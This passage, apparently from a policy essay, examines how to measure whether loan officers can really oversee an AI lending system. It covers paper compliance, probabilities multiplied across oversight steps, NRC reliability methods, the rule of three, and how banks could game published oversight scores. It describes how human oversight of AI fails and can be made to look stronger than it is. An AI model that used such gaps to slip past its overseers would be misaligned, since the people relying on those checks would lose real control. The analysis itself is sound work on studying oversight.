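Critics object that an organisation can meet most of these requirements with documents. Suppose the bank buys a lending system with a "reject" button and a confidence score. It appoints 40 loan officers in writing as overseers, gives them authority to reject any recommendation, and has them take a two-hour course with a quiz. It could then answer "yes" to ALTAI's questions, show an ISO auditor a record of competence, and make a respectable case that it complies with Article 26.

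If an evaluator planted 20 wrong recommendations in the officers' files and the officers caught three on average, every document in the bank's folder would still be accurate. The bank has never had to report how many wrong recommendations its officers catch, which is the figure that matters most to an applicant. Green's wider criticism of oversight policies applies here too, since the folder would make a poor safeguard look like a good one.

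Documents can establish some facts, such as whether an officer has authority to reject a recommendation. It is a problem when a law or standard accepts a document as proof of something only a test can show, such as whether officers notice errors.

| What the bank claims | Evidence it would usually offer | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Officers may reject a recommendation | A written policy | The policy, and a record of what happened when officers rejected one |
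| Officers can reject one in time | A picture of the button | A timed drill with ordinary accounts |
| Officers understand the system's limits | A training register | Questions about cases that the system is known to get wrong |
| Officers catch wrong recommendations | A high average accuracy for the system | Hit and false alarm rates on planted errors |

The first claim is the only one that the usual evidence largely supports. The last is the hardest and most expensive to support, which is probably why so few laws and standards require evidence for it.

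### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

Some financial regulators doubt whether having a human in the loop deserves so much weight. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested in May 2026 that retaining overall accountability is more important.

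For the bank, this could mean that a named executive answers for the lending system's results, whether or not an officer looks at each application. The United Kingdom already makes senior bank managers personally responsible for particular parts of the business. Such an executive has a strong reason to find out how many wrongful refusals get through, and can change the software, the staffing and the targets, which a loan officer can't. Making the executive responsible would therefore answer part of Elish's complaint about operators who take the blame for systems they can't control.

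Accountability doesn't replace control, though, because it usually takes effect after the harm. A person or an automatic check still has to be able to stop a wrongful refusal before it goes out. An executive can also be accountable for a system without knowing much about it, unless the regulator asks for evidence of how it performs.

The regulators' doubts are better understood as a warning against assuming that a reviewer is a safeguard. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that on many tasks where the AI is better than the person, adding a person makes the results worse. Requiring a reviewer in every case could make some banks less accurate while making them look more careful. If a rule instead held banks responsible for their results, they could use reviewers where reviewers help, but applicants would depend on the regulator to check those results.

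### The case for flexible rules

The main defence of loosely worded rules is that AI systems vary too much for a single test. A stop drill is essential for an agent that sends emails by itself, but almost meaningless for a tool that suggests a credit score and then waits. No single minimum for the share of planted errors caught would suit both a loan officer and a radiologist, because their mistakes do different kinds of harm. If the law set one anyway, companies might plant easy errors or train staff to reject more recommendations, which would raise the catch rate without helping applicants.

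A shop with five employees and a chatbot also can't afford a trial with hundreds of seeded errors, and the amended Article 4 reflects this concern about smaller companies. Detailed rules go out of date, too. For instance, a law that required manual approval of each action would have made companies keep a practice that caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

These are good reasons not to prescribe a single test, but they don't justify accepting no test. Directive 3000.09 is flexible about what counts as an appropriate level of human judgment, but it still requires a demonstration that operators can exercise it. The concern for a shop with a chatbot also has little bearing on a bank that decides thousands of loan applications a year and has old files with known outcomes.

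The amended AI Act would allow a similar approach. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and it could use them to advise each deployer to write down which errors its overseers should catch, choose a test that suits the system, and keep the results. The shop could test its chatbot in an afternoon with a dozen awkward questions. The bank would need to plant errors, measure needless overrides, and test again when the provider replaces the model.

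## How can the three measures be combined in one assessment?

Once a bank has tested its override, its screens and its loan officers' training, someone will probably ask for a single score. If that score is an average of the three results, a bank could score well and still let most of its lending system's errors through.

Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose officers notice a wrong recommendation in time with probability 0.8. Once they have noticed it, they know the right response with probability 0.5. Once they give that response, the command works with probability 0.95. Officers control the error only if all three things happen, so

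$$P(\text{error controlled}) = 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.38$$

Out of every 100 errors, officers miss 20, don't know what to do about 40, and give the right command for the other 40, but 2 of those commands fail. Officers therefore control 38 of the 100 errors, though a manager could easily take the three figures' average of 0.75 to mean that they control three quarters.

The average is also a poor guide to what the bank should fix.

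| Improvement | Average | Errors controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Officers know the right response with probability 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Officers notice every error | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| The command always works | 0.77 | 0.40 |

A perfect stop button would save only two more applicants in every 100, while better training in how to respond could save 23.

Engineers make similar calculations in *human reliability analysis*, which estimates how often people will fail at tasks that safety depends on. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) divides an action into detecting, understanding, deciding and executing, plus coordination if several teams are involved. The action fails if any step it needs fails. The NRC adds a separate term for running out of time, because an operator can get every step right and still finish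 too late. In the bank's calculation, noticing an error "in time" therefore has to mean early enough to decide what to do and stop the letter.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* makes a similar argument without numbers. Its conditions for effective oversight are all necessary, so knowledge can't make up for a lack of power. An overseer whose stop button doesn't work has only a "pseudo-option", no matter how well they understand the system.

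### Measuring the steps together

Each probability in the chain is conditional on the step before it. The 0.5 is the share of *noticed* errors that officers know how to handle, so a bank that took this figure from a quiz could get the wrong answer. Suppose the quiz points out 100 errors and officers know the right response to 50 of them, but at work they would notice only 80 of the 100. If they couldn't have handled any of the 20 they miss, they know what to do about 50 of the 80, and they control 47.5% of all errors. If they could have handled all 20, they know what to do about only 30 of the 80, and they control 28.5%.

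A better method is to follow one set of planted errors from the officer's screen to the letter the applicant would receive, and count how many the officers correct. The bank can report the share corrected directly and use the figures for each step to find where errors get through. This method also records what officers do, not just what they know. An officer may recognise a wrongful refusal and still let it stand because rejections count against a target.

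Adding a second reviewer raises a similar problem. If two officers each controlled 38% of errors independently, they would together control $1 - 0.62^2$, or about 62%. But officers who took the same course and read the same screen will tend to miss the same errors, so the pair might do little better than one officer. Under NRC guidance on successive human failures, analysts check whether one failure makes the next more likely before they treat the two as independent.

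### How the criteria match the steps

The three criteria roughly match the three steps. Status information helps officers notice errors, training helps them respond, and the level of control determines whether their commands take effect. The match is only rough mainly because training affects every step. The NRC's method assigns weights to various weaknesses based on how much they increase the probability of error. A weight of 3 triples that probability if there are no other weaknesses.

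| Weakness | Detecting | Understanding | Deciding | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly qualified operator | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| More than four years between training sessions | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Poor training on the limits and failure modes of information sources | 14 | – | – | – |
| Important indicator doesn't stand out | 3 | – | – | – |
| Controls don't make clear whether an action worked | – | – | – | 4.5 |

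The effect of training on detection has the largest weight here. This makes sense for the bank too, because an officer who doesn't know that the system can misread payslips has little reason to open one. Status information also matters after an officer has noticed an error, because the officer may not realise that the recall failed if the screen doesn't show whether a letter has gone out.

A bank shouldn't copy these numbers, which the NRC compiled for nuclear plants and other engineered systems. Some weights in the method are only placeholders. The NRC uses 1.1, for example, where research indicates that a weakness does harm but gives no figures.

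Corrections affect later errors, not the one the officer is reviewing, so they don't fit into the chain. If the system makes 100 errors a month and officers stop 38, then 62 get through. If the officers' corrections reduce the system's errors by a fifth, to 80, about 50 get through, even though the officers still catch the same share. The bank should therefore report the effect of corrections separately.

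### Averages, products and minimums

Statisticians face the same problem when they combine indicators to rank countries. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that in an average, a surplus in one dimension can offset a deficit in another. Three lending systems could have the same average and give officers quite different amounts of control:

| System | Notice | Respond | Command works | Average | Errors controlled |
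|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's system | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Equal at every step | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Unreliable override | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The handbook describes the geometric mean as a way to limit this kind of compensation. For three figures, this is the cube root of their product, which is 0.72 for the bank's system. Geometric means would put the three systems in the right order, but a manager could misread 0.72 as easily as 0.75.

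Multiplying the figures makes sense only if they are probabilities of successive steps. Many assessors will instead have a level of control on a ten-step scale, an average questionnaire rating, and the share of staff who passed a course. They could rescale all three to run from 0 to 1, but the product wouldn't be the probability of anything. An average wouldn't mean much either. The OECD points out that even equal weights are a judgement that every item is worth the same, and that they can disguise a lack of evidence. A bank with only these figures would do better to set a minimum for each and not let a high result on one offset a low result on another.

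A buyer comparing two lending systems can't easily weigh a dozen figures. In a later publication, the OECD defends composite indexes as the best way to summarise certain kinds of qualitative information, but acknowledges that users "easily and often" misinterpret them when they can't tell how the indexes were produced. For human control, the share of planted errors that officers correct before harm occurs is a better headline figure than a composite index, because the bank can measure it directly. The bank should publish the rate of needless overrides beside it.

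### How many trials a claim needs

A good measure can still mislead if it comes from too few trials. Suppose officers complete 30 stop drills without a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the drills are independent, the probability of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the failure rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

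The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It is known as the *rule of three*, and for 30 drills it gives a limit of 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%). So the bank can't rule out that the stop procedure fails one time in ten. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has come to harm. It credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

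To claim a failure rate below 1%, the bank would need about 300 drills without a failure. If one of the original 30 drills had failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 15%. Software could send 300 stop commands overnight, but that would test only whether the command works. Testing whether officers notice errors and respond correctly takes up the officers' time, so banks will be tempted to collect the most evidence about the stop command because it is the quickest to test.

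The results also depend on which officers take part. Suppose 4 of the bank's 40 officers lack the permission they need to stop the letters. If three randomly chosen officers do ten drills each, there is a 72% chance that none of the four is tested, in which case all 30 drills could succeed. If 30 different officers do one drill each, the chance of missing all four is about 0.2%. The rule of three also applies only to the conditions the bank tested, so 30 drills on quiet mornings provide little evidence about a busy afternoon.

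In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that cautious limits like these can give misleading results when people use them in further calculations. If the override has worked in ten drills out of ten, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 26%, so a cautious bank might enter 0.74 for the override in the chain. The override would then look weaker than the officers' ability to notice errors, at 0.8, although nobody has seen it fail. Winkler and colleagues recommend using all the available information, so if the bank has records of thousands of successful overrides with the same mechanism, it should take them into account.

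### What to record

A sound assessment has to record enough for someone else to judge the result and know when it is out of date.

| What to record | For the bank's lending system |
|---|---|
| The task and possible harm | What applicants lose through a wrongful refusal, how soon, and whether the bank can undo it |
| Level of control for each function | What the system does alone when it gathers records, estimates risk, recommends and sends letters, and what officers have the authority to change |
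| Test results | Results for each step and each kind of error, needless overrides, the number of trials, who took part and how busy they were |
| User ratings | Officers' answers about control, status information and corrections, kept apart from the test results |
| Training outcomes | How well officers did before the course, just after it and some months later |
| Triggers for a new test | A new model, screen or permission system, new staff, a heavier workload, or a kind of error that nobody has tested |

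Results for each kind of error matter because officers might catch nearly all the trivial mistakes but few of the serious ones, and one overall figure wouldn't show this.

The template by Gaube and colleagues covers much of the first two rows. Organisations also use it to describe up to three layers of oversight: people who correct single outputs in real time, people who watch for trends and can have the system redesigned or retrained, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. A loan officer can reverse one refusal but can't fix how the system reads overtime pay, so the bank should record who can and how officers can contact them. When Gaube and colleagues tried the template, they found that detailed answers required people who knew the task, the technology and AI governance. An assessor is therefore unlikely to complete it well from documents alone.

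Langer and colleagues don't specify how often to repeat a test, but they mention system updates and staff changes as possible triggers. A bank could start by repeating the tests for the steps that a change might affect. It would need new stop drills after changing its login rules, and new planted errors after changing the model, because the new model will make different mistakes. The bank also has reason to test again as time passes, since in the NRC's method the probability of error starts to rise when operators go more than six months between training sessions.

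User ratings need a separate row because they can move in the opposite direction from performance. George, Suryana and colleagues had 24 people drive a partly automated car in a simulator (*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 2026). On each of eight automated drives, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning, and the driver had to correct it. The driver then rated, from 1 to 10, whether they had had enough control.

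George and colleagues expected people who reacted faster to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of control ($p = 0.01$). One explanation they suggest is that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel like more control. They had predicted 15 links between ratings and behaviour, and the data supported only one. They treat the findings as preliminary because the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community. Even so, an assessor who added such ratings to a performance score could reward slow reactions.

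### When the score is published

If a regulator or a large customer publishes the scores, banks and providers have a reason to raise their scores whether or not doing so improves control. They can start before any test by trying to influence the formula. The OECD handbook notes that countries with low scores prefer a simple average to a geometric mean. Adding more items on topics where they do well would also raise their scores. Suppose a score averages 12 items, ten of which ask for documents. A bank with perfect paperwork, officers who notice half of all errors, and an override that never works would score $(10 + 0.5 + 0)/12$, or 88%.

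A bank could also repeat a test until it gets the result it wants. If its stop procedure fails 10% of the time, a set of 30 drills has about a 4% chance of showing no failures. If the bank runs five sets and reports only the best, the chance that it can report no failures rises to nearly 20%.

Questionnaire ratings may be even easier to raise. In the driving study, only one predicted link between ratings and behaviour held up: people felt the car understood them better when their steering conflicted less with the car's. But the car followed a fixed path and couldn't adapt to anyone. A provider could similarly raise ratings by making a lending system more pleasant to use, without giving officers any more control.

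Basing the score on the share of errors that officers correct gives banks a better incentive, because the same improvement raises the score most at the weakest step. But a bank could still plant easy errors or send only its best officers. An outside assessor could make this harder by choosing the errors and picking the officers at random. The bank should also commit to a pass mark and a number of trials in advance, and report every attempt.

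The assessor can then compare the score with what happens to real applicants. If officers catch nearly all the misread overtime in tests but successful appeals keep revealing the same mistake, the bank needs to find out why before it publishes the score again. The planted errors may have been too easy to spot, or the officers may have had more time for each file than they usually do.
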